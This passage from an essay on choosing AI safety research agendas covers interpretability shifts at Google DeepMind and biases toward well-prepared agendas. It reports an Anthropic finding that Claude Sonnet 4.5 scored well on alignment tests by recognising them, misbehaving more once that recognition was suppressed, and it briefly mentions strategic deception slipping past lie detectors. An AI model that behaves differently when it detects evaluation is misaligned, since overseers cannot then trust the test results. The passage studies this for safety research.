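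Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many candidate concepts. The team judged its progress by how accurately these concepts reproduced the original activity, and later concluded that it had learned little in the first six months about whether the method was useful. It learned much more from practical tasks. The team had expected detectors built from these concepts to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The method was still good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for, so the team gave it lower priority without abandoning it.

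A result from Anthropic influenced DeepMind's thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% misbehaviour rate on the company's existing alignment tests because it had become good at recognising them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of this fix came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better after years of investment.

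Google DeepMind dropped the complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal but still uses its researchers' skills, such as manipulating a model's internals and testing rival explanations of its behaviour. It now aims to spend no more than about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a practical task to check the result.

These two shifts were close to the easiest version of the problem, because experienced researchers stayed in their own field and kept many of their tools, but Anthropic's still took about a year. Late concentration would also move hundreds of people onto a research agenda they do not know.

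Neither decision is necessarily final. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that networks are far easier to interpret than researchers had believed. He estimated that about 90% of the neuron signals in one model each had one main function. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important result but thinks some of the excitement was excessive. If the result holds up, the goal that both laboratories moved away from may deserve more funding again, which is a good reason to write down in advance what would reverse a decision.

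### Why the best-prepared agenda looks best

Preparation can bias the choice between research agendas. An agenda with good test models and software produces results sooner, and decision-makers may mistake the number of results for quality. Suppose two agendas are equally promising, and each experiment has a 30% chance of a striking success. By the time of the decision, the prepared agenda has run 12 experiments and the other has run three. The prepared agenda has a 99% chance of at least one striking success, compared with 66% for the other.

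The measures may also favour the prepared agenda. Better reconstruction scores made work on sparse autoencoders appear to be progressing steadily, but the people developing the method had chosen those scores. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who had been sceptical for years, blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's continued dominance and thought the disappointment was entirely foreseeable, though that is easy to say in hindsight. But people who have spent three years preparing an agenda know its strengths best, and their jobs depend on convincing others of those strengths.

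A third bias works against research that is hard to specify. Another commenter argued that planning by expected payoff steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest practical steps. Both can be right about different agendas. Written plans, pass marks and exercises suit the practical steps, but an agenda still looking for its main concept would fail every exercise described above.

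Funders can reduce these biases in several ways, none of them complete:

- **Equal trials.** Each agenda gets the same number of attempts, the same compute and the same reserved test models, and the deciders compare success rates. This corrects the 12-to-three imbalance, but it still favours agendas that can show results on today's models. Google DeepMind warns that researchers can also fit a method to the test. A lie detector that only catches a model openly planning to lie would do well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.
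- **Tests chosen by rivals.** Supporters of each agenda propose the test they think another agenda will fail. Some will propose impossible tests, so a referee has to reject those.
- **Independent deciders.** People with no stake in the outcome are less likely to defend an agenda. In a field of several hundred people, however, most of those who understand the evidence have worked on one of the candidates or with someone who has.
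- **Job guarantees.** If staff on the losing agendas keep their salaries for a year, they have less reason to fight the decision. For 50 people at $250,000 each, that would cost $12.5 million.
- **A protected share for work that is hard to specify.** Senior researchers judge it by reading it, without milestones. The risk is that weak work survives there indefinitely, because nobody has agreed what failure would look like.

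If the decision-makers still can't tell whether an agenda is ahead because it is more promising or because it is better prepared, they can prepare the runner-up to the same standard and repeat the comparison. That might take two months, which is an acceptable delay in a 30-month window but probably not in a 13-month one.
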